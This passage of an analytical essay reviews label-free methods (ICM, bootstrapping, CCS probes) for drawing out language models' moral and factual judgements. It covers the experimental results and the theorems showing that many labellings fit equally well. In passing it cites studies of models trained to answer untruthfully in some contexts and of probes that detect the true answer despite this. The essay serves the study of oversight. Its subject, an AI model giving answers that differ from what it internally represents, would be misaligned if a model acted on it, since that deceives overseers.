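The gender task gives the best evidence that ICM can go beyond human judgement. Five annotators averaged 60% accuracy on it, and answers can be checked independently against the bloggers' own statements about themselves.

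Alpaca is the closest to a moral task, and ICM beat the human labels there by 2.5 points. But the correct answer on Alpaca is the majority verdict of four annotators, while each training example had a label from only one. ICM's lead therefore shows that its labels captured the majority view better than individual annotators' labels did, not that ICM can find a right answer the majority misses.

The TruthfulQA figure is probably too high, because the consistency rule for that task used the answer key. It required two answers to the same question to share a label whenever the key gave them the same one. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the biggest European city that does not host a national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers, and the rule forces the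 model to mark all four true or all four false. A model that confidently marks London false therefore gets the other three right without having to judge them separately. The hospital could not write such a rule for moral claims without already knowing which ones are true.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant. They trained a reward model, which scores replies, on 6,000 pairs of replies labelled by ICM, then used it to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000. The final reward model scored 75.0% on a standard test, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels. They then used each reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku by reinforcement learning. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of head-to-head comparisons, as judged by the reward model for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

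A later version of the paper repeated the experiment with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, and the advantage disappeared. The two assistants were about equal on average, with the ICM one better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code. Neither experiment removed human direction entirely, since the prompt asked which reply was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter summary of the work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues accept that people still have to supply a task description or a set of principles. In a moral search, the wording of the question would also provide direction, and "Is this wrong?" might lead to a different labelling from "Would most people object to this?"

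### The poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues used the search for a preference for poems about the sun to test this dependence on what the model already associates with the question. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems and kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun". They told the 70-billion-parameter Llama model only to judge which poem was better. ICM's labels matched the preference for sun poems no better than chance.

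The preference was perfectly consistent and depended on a single word, so a model that saw a few correct labels could probably have learned it. ICM saw none, so it presumably found labels that fitted some other idea of quality, and those labels may have scored well. Without the correct labels to compare against, the researchers would have had no sign that ICM had failed.

Suppose a moral truth differed from every view the model associates with the word "wrong". As in the sun example, ICM could find it only if the model already represented it and the question made it salient.

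### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

Shrivastava and colleagues tested which of ICM's components matter by building simpler methods and running them on the same datasets. They compared the model's accuracy when asked directly with its accuracy when given a long prompt of correctly labelled examples, and measured how much of that gap each method closed. If the model scored 50% when asked directly and 70% with the correct examples, a method that reached 65% would close three quarters of the gap.

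Their simplest method, putting a few examples with random labels into the prompt, closed 53 to 93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. The labels carried no information, but the examples showed the model what kind of task it was doing. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of prompts with correct labels, so a high score there is weak evidence that the search itself helped.

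The most successful method combined a consistency rule with bootstrapping, which uses the model's answers from one round as examples in the next. The model first answers without examples. Some of its answers, half "True" and half "False", go into prompts with eight examples, and the answers to those go into prompts with 128. After each round, the method removes contradictions by keeping the most confident answer and adjusting those that conflict with it. It closed 83 to 100% of the gap, or 91 to 99% when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the labels instead of using prompts. Restricting the examples to the most confident answers added little after the first round.

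Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping and logical consistency are the most useful parts of ICM, while Wen and colleagues attribute most of its success to mutual predictability. In Wen and colleagues' tests, dropping the consistency rule made only a moderate difference on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it almost always led the search to give every claim the same label.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. Bootstrapping never calculates mutual predictability, but it chooses each label because the other labels make it probable. It may therefore raise mutual predictability indirectly, as Shrivastava and colleagues point out. Wen and colleagues' version of ICM for large datasets works in a similar way. It splits the examples into groups, trains the model on all but one group, relabels that group and fixes contradictions, but it omits the step that accepts or rejects a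 label according to the score. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against the need for ICM's elaborate search than against the value of labels that predict one another. Roger, who took part in the comparison, had at first found the combination of consistency and mutual predictability very promising. After the follow-up experiments, Roger was more sceptical that mutual predictability is essential.

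The simpler methods also have practical advantages. Every ICM step needs at least one pass through the model for each label already in the set, so doubling the number of claims roughly quadruples the work. ICM took hours on four high-end processors to label 256 examples with the larger Llama model, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Shrivastava and colleagues also failed to reproduce ICM's results with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. The hospital would not know when to stop, because finding the peak requires an answer key. Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping in place of ICM in their tests with distracting features, on the grounds that it was similarly accurate and needed much less computation.

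These methods are unlikely to teach a model much that it does not already know. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 points, but labels from the simpler methods mostly gave no improvement or reduced accuracy to near chance. They did not test ICM at that size.

### What the score rewards

One of Wen and colleagues' control experiments suggests that ICM's labels express the model's own concept of the task. They added random errors to correct labels until these were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models that learned from ICM's labels still did better than models that learned from the randomly corrupted ones. This is probably because ICM's errors follow the model's own understanding of the task, so the labels form a pattern that the model can extend, whereas random errors disrupt the pattern.

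*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account of such methods. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the log probability that the model assigns to the whole set, with each answer conditional on the ones before it. Mutual predictability is a variant that conditions each answer on all the others.

In their example, a model expects that 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% split evenly between mustard and something else on burgers, and between ketchup and something else on fries. So 35% of people choose mustard for burgers and 35% choose ketchup for fries, but only 17.5% choose both. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most coherent pair of answers, even though neither is the most popular answer to its question. Mutual predictability favours this pair even more strongly, because each mayonnaise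 answer makes the other certain, and would still favour it if only 1% of people liked mayonnaise.

The same arithmetic can favour a strict moral theory over common opinion. Suppose the model gives a 1% chance that a strict theory lies behind a list of 100 labels, and a 50% chance that a looser, popular outlook does. The theory predicts each of its labels with probability 0.99, and the popular outlook predicts each of its labels with probability 0.9. The theory's labelling then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.99^100, or about 0.0037, while the popular one has 0.5 × 0.9^100, or about 0.000013. The theory's labelling is more probable because its advantage on each label is multiplied across 100 claims, while its low starting probability is counted only once. Real models may not represent any moral theory this firmly, and where they represent common opinion more firmly, the popular labelling will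 be more probable instead.

Qiu and colleagues also saw a minority pattern spread through a set of answers. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, and repeatedly had it rewrite each answer in light of the others. After 2,048 rounds, it was answering the scientific questions in the style of the emotional ones, calling photosynthesis a "sacred invitation". They chose this setup because it showed the effect most clearly, and two other setups gave weaker results in the same direction. The experiment measured style and used free-form answers instead of true-or-false labels, so it only illustrates how a search for coherence can lead to a single style.

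Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model's knowledge rules out most coherent but false sets of answers, because they conflict with what the model learned in training. They add that the search can still settle on a false set if the true answers are not more coherent, as measured by the model, than a typical set. They leave open whether the model's knowledge is enough to single out one best set.

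The score works for any concept the model already has, which is useful for some purposes. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses ICM to infer what a given persona would say, on the grounds that a position on one issue constrains positions on related ones. Alizadeh and colleagues use the same algorithm to label moral benchmarks.

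## What coherence search has returned on moral questions

In January 2026, Alizadeh and colleagues used ICM to test whether pretrained models have a capacity for moral judgement without being taught it. They ran it with four models from 2024 that anyone can download: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B.

### Accuracy on two moral benchmarks

The moral claims came from two collections with published answer keys. The Commonsense Norm Bank contains crowdsourced verdicts on everyday behaviour, and ETHICS contains scenarios grouped by moral theory. Alizadeh and colleagues drew 2,024 claims at random from Norm Bank and 1,024 from each of four parts of ETHICS. One ETHICS prompt gives the statement "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat" and the claim "What I did was clearly wrong". The prompt ends with "I think this Claim is", and the model completes it with "True" or "False".

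On Norm Bank, the smaller pretrained Llama model did little better than guessing when asked directly, and the larger one was about 75% accurate. The chat versions scored about 8 points higher. ICM's labels matched the answer key on at least 81% of the claims with every model. The table gives the pretrained models' percentage accuracy on ETHICS for the combinations that Alizadeh and colleagues quote.

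| Part of ETHICS | Model | Asking directly | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 86 |
| Commonsense | Mistral 7B | 67 | 96 |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 3.1 8B | about 58 | 80 |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 3.1 70B | under 80 | 94 |
| Utilitarian | Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 60 |
| Utilitarian | Llama 3.1 70B | 76 | 82 |
| Utilitarian | Mistral 7B | 49 | 60 |

ICM also beat the chat models on ETHICS, even when the chat models' prompts included many human-labeled examples. Fine-tuning the pretrained models on ICM's labels improved results slightly more. Three of the four models fine-tuned this way did slightly better on Norm Bank than models fine-tuned on human labels, and the two groups were about equal on most parts of ETHICS. But Alizadeh and colleagues describe the human-label baseline as a fine-tuned chat model, so the two groups may differ in their starting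 models as well as their labels.

Some of the gain over asking directly may have little to do with ICM's search. Shrivastava and colleagues found that four examples with random labels raised accuracy by about 10 and 13 points on two tasks with no moral content. The utilitarian gains in the table are 6 to 11 points, so random labels might have produced them too. The commonsense gains of 21 and 29 points are harder to explain this way. Alizadeh and colleagues don't report a random-label control, which would have settled the question with little extra work.

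They also report no check for whether the benchmarks' labels leaked into the training data. Both benchmarks had been online for years before these models were trained, and training on a benchmark's labels could make them unusually easy for a model to predict from one another.

The consistency rule may have contributed little. Alizadeh and colleagues give the example that A cannot be better than B while B is better than A, which applies only to the utilitarian pairs. Norm Bank contains opposite versions of its yes-or-no statements, but a random sample would rarely include both. The study used about 199,000 Norm Bank examples for training elsewhere, and a random sample of 2,024 from a pool that size would include the opposite of any given statement only about 1% of the time. Unless they kept opposite statements together when sampling, the Norm Bank results must have come almost entirely from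 mutual predictability.

### What the answer keys record

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*) built Norm Bank to train Delphi. They merged about 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers from existing datasets and rewrote them in a common format. They call the result descriptive, meaning that it records what the participants judged without certifying that they were right.

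Many of the judgements are not about morality in a narrow sense. Alizadeh and colleagues give the example "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", which is false as a matter of manners. Delphi, which was trained on Norm Bank, labels speaking loudly in a library as rude and mixing bleach with ammonia as dangerous. An accuracy of 81% therefore measures agreement with a crowd about etiquette and prudence as well as right and wrong. Norm Bank also includes the commonsense items from ETHICS, so good results on both benchmarks do not independently confirm each other.

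Jiang and colleagues give a reason to think that crowd judgements could lead to moral truth. They draw on a procedure that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, which looks for patterns in many people's judgements about particular cases and states them as general principles. They argue that if there are objective moral truths, refining and filtering common sense might converge on them. They compare this to science, which began from ordinary perception. Even if there are no such truths, the procedure still gives a consistent picture of the moral views many people share. They add that crowds also share prejudices, and that Rawls later allowed principles of justice to overrule common opinion.

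A realist could see ICM as a crude version of this refinement, since it changes labels that do not fit the rest. But the accuracy figures cannot show whether the refinement works. If the search corrected a prejudice that the crowdworkers shared, the correction would be scored as an error, because the answer key contains the same prejudice.

ETHICS is more selective. For *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) recruited workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain to write scenarios. Other workers relabelled the scenarios, and the researchers discarded any with low agreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. For the longer commonsense items, they used posts from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, keeping only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. These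 criteria would probably have excluded the nurse's case.

This makes sense for a test of whether a model knows basic moral norms. But when every remaining item has a clear majority verdict, a method that perfectly recovers the majority view scores 100%, and so does one that perfectly recovers the moral truth, if the majority is right about these easy cases. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) uses 2,000 ETHICS items to study whether social pressure changes a model's answers. It treats the labels as a reference point and explicitly not as objective moral truth.

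The definitions of the labels also refer to ordinary opinion. In the commonsense part, "true" means that, by commonsense moral judgement, the narrator clearly should not have done something. A claim about what someone deserves counts as reasonable if an impartial observer could see why an everyday person would make it. The labels also depend on whose opinion is collected. Annotators in India agreed with the commonsense answer key on 93.9% of the test items. Mistral's 96% comes from a different sample, but it suggests that ICM can match the North American and British verdicts at least as closely as people from another country do.

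The "utilitarian" part matches its name least. Hendrycks and colleagues asked workers to write two scenarios and rank them by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, from the perspective of a typical person in the United States. In one pair, the narrator learns they have cancer either on their birthday or on their wedding day, and the birthday is ranked as less unpleasant. A utilitarian judges an act by how it affects everyone's well-being, but nobody in these scenarios has to choose an act, and the ranking depends only on one person's pleasure.

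The low utilitarian scores may be due to the wording of the prompt. In the example Alizadeh and colleagues give, the question is which statement is more "useful", but the claim that follows is that statement A is more "pleasant". Both statements describe an afternoon of hide-and-seek with a younger brother. He giggles in one, and in the other he is tired enough to nap without whining. The giggling is probably more pleasant and the nap more useful. Alizadeh and colleagues instead attribute the low scores to the difficulty of weighing trade-offs and adding up consequences for several people, but the items require neither. The task doesn't require a sophisticated model either. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained ALBERT, a small model from 2019, on the labels, it reached 81.9% on the ordinary test items and 67.4% on a harder set.

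### Human-rights statements about 213 identities

Alizadeh and colleagues also looked for social bias, using a test that Jiang and colleagues devised for Delphi. It combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, such as women, Muslims, poor people and people from Norway, to give 8,094 statements. Each has a present-tense version ("poor people have the right to own property") and an ideal version ("poor people should have the right to own property"). A model makes an error when it fails to affirm a right.

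Pretrained models made errors on 11.97% of the statements on average and chat models on 9.85%, while ICM's labels were wrong on 4.1%. The biggest improvements, more than 60%, were for appearance, continent of origin, race and ethnicity, and socioeconomic status. ICM helped least with religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. Every model made fewer errors with the ideal wording than with the present-tense wording.

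The ideal statements are a poor test of a coherence search because the right answer to all of them is "true". Even the prohibitions are worded so that they are true, as in "should not be held in slavery". Marking everything as true, the useless labelling that ICM's consistency rule is meant to exclude, would therefore get a perfect score. The present-tense statements are a better test because seven of the 38 describe violations, such as being tortured, so marking everything as true would get 18% of the statements wrong.

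The present tense also makes some statements ambiguous. "People from North Korea have the right of freedom of opinion" can mean that they have a moral claim to it or that their government grants it. A model that answers "false" may be describing the law accurately, but the test counts this as bias. Almost a third of the statements are about people from particular countries.

The improvement might have come from applying equal rights across groups, or from simply continuing a pattern in the labels. Once the prompt includes "true" labels for claims that women, Muslims and poor people have a right to education, "true" is the predictable label for the next group. Adding some rights that ought to depend on the group could help distinguish these explanations. If the model's labels depend on the reasons for equal treatment, it should still label "toddlers should have the right to marry" false after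 200 claims affirming other groups' right to marry.

### Training an assistant on the labels

In the last experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues used ICM to label 4,000 Norm Bank examples and trained a Mistral-based reward model on those labels. They used this model to label the rest of the roughly 199,000 training examples, then trained a final reward model on the whole set. The final model reached 71.3 to 75.4% accuracy on held-out claims, close to a reward model trained on human labels but below the 81% that ICM achieved in the main experiment. They then used each of these two reward models to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. The assistant trained without human labels won 71.7% of the comparisons between the two.

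This result is hard to interpret because Alizadeh and colleagues do not say who or what judged the comparisons. A judge that favoured one reward model's style could produce such a margin without any difference in moral quality. The version they published in conference proceedings in July 2026 omits the experiment. The figures for the two benchmarks and for bias are the same in both versions.

### Latent moral reasoning or recovered consensus

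Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have latent moral reasoning abilities, which methods like ICM can activate. The evidence supports part of this conclusion, that the models contain much of the information needed to predict common moral verdicts. Otherwise, no labelling procedure could have extracted it without an answer key. If the result holds up when compared with random labels and checked for leakage, developers could avoid a great deal of annotation.

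Calling this "reasoning" is a stronger assertion. The models gave a one-word answer to each claim, without reasons. A model that had only learned how English speakers usually react to expired meat and neglected dogs would give the same answer as one that had worked out why the act is wrong.

Researchers could separate the two by examining where the model's labels disagree with the answer key. There are about 385 disagreements among the 2,024 Norm Bank claims, where accuracy was 81%, and about 41 among the 1,024 commonsense items, where it was 96%. Researchers could show these claims to people who have time to think and discuss, without revealing which label came from the model. If these judges preferred the model's label most of the time, ICM would have found something better than a crowdworker's first reaction. The judges would still be human, so their agreement could show that the labels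 match considered opinion but not that this opinion is right.

A second test would use cases where people's verdicts depend on something irrelevant. People often prefer a treatment that "saves 200 of 600 patients" to one under which "400 of 600 patients die", although the outcomes are the same. The labels should change with the wording if they recover what people would say, but not if they are based on the moral considerations. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed a similar effect in a model they had trained on the pleasantness rankings. The model rated "My cup is half full" at 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" at −1.7.

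Collections of disputed cases would be useful too. Scherrer and colleagues wrote 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, including one in which a terminally ill mother asks for help to die, and Hendrycks and colleagues set aside about 1,000 Reddit posts on which voters were split. Such cases have no clear majority verdict, so researchers couldn't use an ordinary accuracy score, but they could check whether ICM's labels are uncertain where people are divided. They may not be, because Canavan and colleagues found that label-free methods are about as confident on political value claims as on arithmetic.

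Nobody appears to have published these tests, and later label-free work on moral data is scarce. Reblitz-Richardson's probes from August 2026 come closest in subject, but they were trained on 32 labelled pairs for each category of moral concern. They distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones rather than right from wrong.

### The same search with a named group

In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (June 2026), Mahbub, Pei and Feng applied ICM to questions on which groups are known to disagree. They wanted to recover each group's views without asking its members, so that a chatbot could represent them. They used survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA, covering 13 countries, and OpinionQA, covering American Democrats, Republicans and independents. They also used open-ended answers to political questions and preferences about how a chatbot should answer, grouped into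 four personas, such as one that likes direct, concise facts.

Their survey prompts name the group. One contains a question about whether women should have the same rights as men and the claim that most people from Brazil would answer "Should". It ends with "I think this Claim is", like the prompts that Alizadeh and colleagues used. The pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama model labels such claims using ICM, separately for each group. The chat version then receives the labelled claims as examples in its prompt and predicts the group's answers to new questions.

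With ICM's labels as examples, the chat model predicted 71.7% of answers correctly on GlobalOpinionQA and 81.9% on OpinionQA. With gold labels, meaning the majority answers in the surveys, it scored 71.2% and 81.0%. Without examples, it scored 63.9% and 69.5%. On the chatbot preferences, it scored 78.7% with ICM's labels and 79.2% with gold labels. Pei's thesis on the method, *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), reports 77.4% and 78.0% there, but it belongs to the same line of work and is not an independent replication.

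Mahbub and colleagues then tested, as Wen and colleagues had, whether coherence helps beyond making the labels accurate. Suppose ICM gets 80 of 100 labels right. Making ten right labels wrong and ten wrong labels right keeps accuracy at 80%, but the errors no longer fit the pattern ICM found. The researchers randomly scrambled ICM's labels this way and used them as examples. They report that this lowered accuracy by roughly eight points on both surveys. Their detailed results for GlobalOpinionQA show a smaller drop, from 71.7% to 67.0%, with no difference in one of the four subsets. Across six models and four datasets, the scrambled labels did worse than ICM's in 23 of 24 cases, so the direction of the effect is well supported even if its size is uncertain.

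This control shows that coherent examples help a model infer whose views it should predict. A set of labels with a few errors can still resemble a typical Republican's answers, and the model can extend that pattern to new questions. Because the control held accuracy constant, it does not show that coherence makes any individual label more likely to be true.

ICM's labels brought no significant improvement for Nigeria, Russia or American independents, and they made predictions for Brazil worse. Predictions for Turkey and Jordan improved a lot. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that the method works less well for populations that are underrepresented in the training text. That may explain the result for Nigeria, but independents are not rare in American text. They hold a mixture of views, so a coherence search may have no single pattern to find. On three of the four datasets, the smallest OLMo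 model also did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples.

A follow-up experiment on Nigeria shows especially clearly that a more coherent set of answers can be less accurate. The researchers fixed the labels for four questions on which ICM was least confident, using the survey's answers, and ran the search again. Accuracy on new questions rose by more than 30 points to 70%, compared with only 42% when they fixed randomly chosen answers instead. The coherence score fell, which was expected because fixing labels restricts the search, but this means the first search had produced a more coherent and less accurate picture of Nigerian opinion.

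Consistency in the narrower logical sense was not a reliable sign of accuracy either. When Mahbub and colleagues asked separately about the two opposite answers to each GlobalOpinionQA question, the pretrained model, given no examples, usually accepted exactly one of them, as logic requires, but it was right only 54% of the time.

The study shows that the result of a coherence search depends on whose views the prompt asks for. The researchers kept the model, the score and the settings the same and changed only the group's name. ICM's labels were about 89% accurate for Democrats and 90% accurate for Republicans, although the two groups give opposite answers to many of the questions. The labellings do not contradict each other, because "most Democrats would say yes" and "most Republicans would say no" can both be true. But if we remove the names and keep only the answers, we get two incompatible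 outlooks, each coherent enough for the model to identify and extend, and the score gives no basis for choosing between them.

The moral prompts that Alizadeh and colleagues used include the phrase "I think this Claim is" but don't identify the speaker, so the model has to infer what kind of person is speaking from the surrounding text. It might infer an ordinary English-speaking internet user, whose verdicts would agree well with both benchmarks. It might instead draw on a view of its own. Running ICM on the same claims with "most Americans would say that" added would help decide between these possibilities. If very few labels changed, the unnamed speaker would be hard to distinguish from the American majority.

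ICM's answers depend on the prompt, but this doesn't show that moral truth is relative to groups. ICM might also return a coherent set of answers if prompted for what flat-earth believers would say about the shape of the planet, even though those answers would be false.

### A run on everyday dilemmas

There is only anecdotal evidence of what happens when the prompt names no group and there is no consensus to recover. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) collects 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions and the human values behind them. A forum user trying to replicate ICM ran a version of it on these dilemmas and had the system explain its labelling every 100 calls.

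By about halfway through the run, the explanations had settled on contrasting restraint, self-care and keeping to principles with assertive, duty-bound risk-taking for a moral end. The user compared this to PCA because the search seemed to have found a major way the actions differed. When the user ran the method on TruthfulQA, the explanations described one set as factually correct and the other as myths and misconceptions.

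This was a single informal run, and a model's explanation of its labels may not describe what produced them. But a coherence search could plausibly find this division, because whether an action is bold or cautious is easy to recognise and applies to many dilemmas. The division does not separate right from wrong. The nurse who gave the painkiller would fall on the assertive side, but the hospital could not infer from that whether the act was wrong.

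## Why many moral labellings pass the same consistency test

Changing the name of a group in the prompt made ICM return a different coherent set of answers. CCS constrains the answers even less. Farquhar and colleagues proved that its loss can be equally low for every possible labelling of the questions, so a low loss alone cannot show that the labels are true.

### Four outlooks on six claims

Suppose the hospital tests a model on six claims of the form "X is wrong". The table shows how people with four different moral outlooks might label them. The labels are simplified, since utilitarians, Kantians and animal-rights campaigners disagree among themselves.

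| It is wrong to… | Consensus | Act utilitarianism | Strict Kantianism | Animal-rights persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| push one person to their death to save five | True | False | True | True |
| eat factory-farmed meat | False | True | False | True |
| lie to a murderer about where the victim is | False | False | True | False |
| break a promise for a small gain | True | False | True | True |
| torture someone for fun | True | True | True | True |
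| buy luxuries while others starve | False | True | False | False |

Act utilitarianism applies the utilitarian standard to each act separately. It permits the push because five deaths are worse than one, and condemns the luxuries because the money would do more good if spent on food. Strict Kantianism forbids using a person merely as a means and forbids lying even to a murderer. The animal-rights persona differs from the consensus only on meat.

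All four labellings agree about torture, and the utilitarian and Kantian labels differ on everything else. But the Kantian labels differ from the consensus only on lying to the murderer. If a readout matches the consensus on five of the six claims, it could be a slightly faulty record of the consensus or an exact record of strict Kantianism.

### A perfect score for any labelling

Farquhar and colleagues prove in their first theorem that, for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe has the lowest possible CCS loss and sorts the questions by exactly that property. The property could be "an act utilitarian would call this wrong" or "this question has an even number of letters".

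Let h be 1 for a question that has the property and 0 for one that lacks it. The proof constructs a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text.

1. The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.
2. One of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the smaller output is 0 and the confidence loss is 0² = 0.
3. Both losses are squares and cannot be negative, so a total of 0 is the lowest possible.
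4. The averaged answer is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h, so the probe answers "yes" exactly when the question has the property.

No step uses the meaning of h.

The outputs of a real probe never reach 0 or 1, so suppose they are 0.95 and 0.05 instead. For a claim that a labelling marks true, the probe gives 0.95 to "Yes" and 0.05 to "No". The consistency loss is 0 and the confidence loss is 0.05² = 0.0025. For a claim that the labelling marks false, the probe swaps the two outputs and the losses stay the same. The total loss over the six claims is therefore 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015 for every column of the table.

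The total is also 0.015 for each of the 2⁶ = 64 ways of labelling the six claims. In one of them, torture for fun is acceptable and the other five acts are wrong. Another is the error theorist's labelling, in which none of the acts is wrong. More confident outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 do not help to choose between the labellings, because they lower the total to 0.0006 for all 64.

### Changing the answers without changing the loss

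Unlike the idealized probe in the first theorem, a fitted probe is more confident about some claims than others, and its two outputs rarely add up to exactly 1. By the second theorem, for any probe and any labelling, there is another probe that has the same loss as the original and produces the chosen labelling. These irregularities therefore cannot give the true labelling a lower loss than its rivals.

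The new probe keeps the original probe's output p wherever the original already gives the chosen answer, and replaces it with 1 − p everywhere else.

Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" on whether it is wrong to lie to the murderer. Its averaged answer is 0.85, which agrees with the strict Kantian. Replacing the outputs with 0.1 and 0.8 changes the average to 0.15, which is the consensus answer. The theorem uses the corrected loss, whose confidence term squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. These numbers are 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8 before the change, and 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2 after it. The smallest is 0.1 both times, so the confidence loss stays at 0.01. The consistency loss also stays at 0.01, since it is (0.9 − 0.8)² before the change and (0.1 − 0.2)² after it.

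The same argument works for any outputs:

1. The gap inside the consistency loss is p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) = p⁺ + p⁻ − 1. After the replacement it is (1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1 = 1 − p⁺ − p⁻. This is the same number with the opposite sign, so its square is unchanged.
2. The replacement only reorders the four numbers in the confidence term, so the smallest is unchanged.
3. An averaged answer of a becomes 1 − a, which is on the other side of 0.5. (An answer of exactly 0.5 would stay where it is, so the argument assumes that there are no exact ties.)
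4. The total loss is a sum over questions, so we can reverse the answers to any selection of them and the total stays the same.

Under the original, uncorrected loss, the replacement would lower the total in the example from 0.05 to 0.02. But that loss still cannot distinguish an answer from its opposite, because of the sign problem: swapping the two outputs reverses the answer and leaves the loss unchanged.

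CCS is so permissive because, as the fourth step shows, no term in its loss connects the answer about lying with the answer about promises. ICM connects them through mutual predictability.

Researchers often describe identifiability by listing the ways a solution can change without affecting its fit to the data. For example, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) distinguishes a strong form, in which only the order, scale and offset of the recovered features remain open, from a weak form, in which the features may also be mixed together. The CCS loss rules out none of the 64 possible labellings of the six claims. An anchor case for one claim would leave 32, because it has no bearing on the other five. The hospital would therefore need six anchors, which means answering every question itself. If CCS left only the sign open, two labellings would remain, one the reverse of the other, and a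 single anchor would decide between them.

### What a linear probe can express and what training finds

The theorems show that suitable probes exist, but not that a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, can express them or that training would find them.

With a short list of claims, restricting the search to linear probes rules out few labellings. A linear probe can give almost any set of scores to a set of texts if there are fewer texts than activations. Six claims make twelve texts, and a layer usually has a thousand activations or more. Subtracting the averages excludes two of the 64 labellings, the one that marks all six claims true and the one that marks them all false. For each of the other 62, a linear probe could normally bring the loss as close to zero as we like. Burns and colleagues fitted their probes to about 600 questions per dataset, using 1,024 activations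 from UnifiedQA, so a probe could still fit many different labellings. Roger found in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that the resulting probes had severely overfitted their training questions.

With tens of thousands of claims, a linear probe cannot express most labellings, only those that follow a direction in the model's activations. This rules out labelling claims by coin toss, and probably by whether they have an even number of letters. It does not rule out labelling them by consensus, or by the verdicts of a utilitarian or a compliance officer, if the model represents these. These are the labellings that the hospital is most likely to mistake for the model's own view.

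Testing the probe on new claims has the same weakness. It can expose a probe that has memorised arbitrary labels, but not one that tracks consensus, because that probe will track consensus on the new claims too. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an exact ambiguity of this kind. Probes fitted only on cases where a model complied with its instructions could not separate the true answer from the prescribed one, and further tests on similar cases did not reveal the problem. When labelled examples from other contexts were added, a probe recovered the truth perfectly in the main test. The hospital has no such examples for the claims on which the table's columns differ.

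CCS returns one of the remaining probes, and which one depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. Farquhar and colleagues say the prompt, the training algorithm and the choice of model may influence the result, but they know of no robust argument that any of these favours knowledge.

Even the random starting point can change the result. Schouten and Bloem fitted CCS 30 times to SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The median accuracy was 86%, but individual runs ranged from 49% to 90%. They also found that the confidence term favours directions of large variation. When they used that term alone on film reviews, the average cosine between the fitted direction and the direction of greatest variation was over 0.5. This bias favours salient features, whether or not they concern truth. When Canavan and colleagues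 added features to mathematics problems, a sycophancy feature lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points, while a change of tense usually made less than 2 points of difference.

Inductive bias can also favour the truth. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reports tests on models trained to give untruthful answers in certain contexts. Probes on the middle layers, including ones fitted without labels, generalised well from truthful contexts to untruthful ones. The models evidently still represented the right answer while giving a wrong one, and the probes detected it. CCS can therefore succeed despite the theorems, which show that any success is due to how the model represents truth and to the biases of the search. The researchers could tell that these biases favoured the truth because they knew the right answers.

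### Why subtracting the averages does not remove a distractor

Subtracting the averages removes the effect of the answer word. CCS also penalizes a probe that reads only an irrelevant property of the question, such as its topic, because that property is the same in both halves of a pair. If the probe gave 0.95 to both halves, its consistency loss would be 0.81.

A combination of the topic and the answer word avoids this penalty. Suppose half of the hospital's questions are about patients and half are about colleagues. The combination is the product of two numbers, one for the answer word (1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No") and one for the topic (1 for patients and −1 for colleagues).

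| Text | Answer word | Topic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient question, "Yes" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patient question, "No" | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Colleague question, "Yes" | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Colleague question, "No" | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The answer word averages 1 over the "Yes" texts and −1 over the "No" texts, so subtracting each group's average sets it to 0 in every text. The product of the answer word and the topic averages 0 over each group, so the subtraction doesn't change it. The product also has opposite values in the two halves of every pair, which is what CCS looks for. A probe that uses the product therefore labels every question about a patient "yes" and every question about a colleague "no". This is the probe from the first theorem, with the topic as h.

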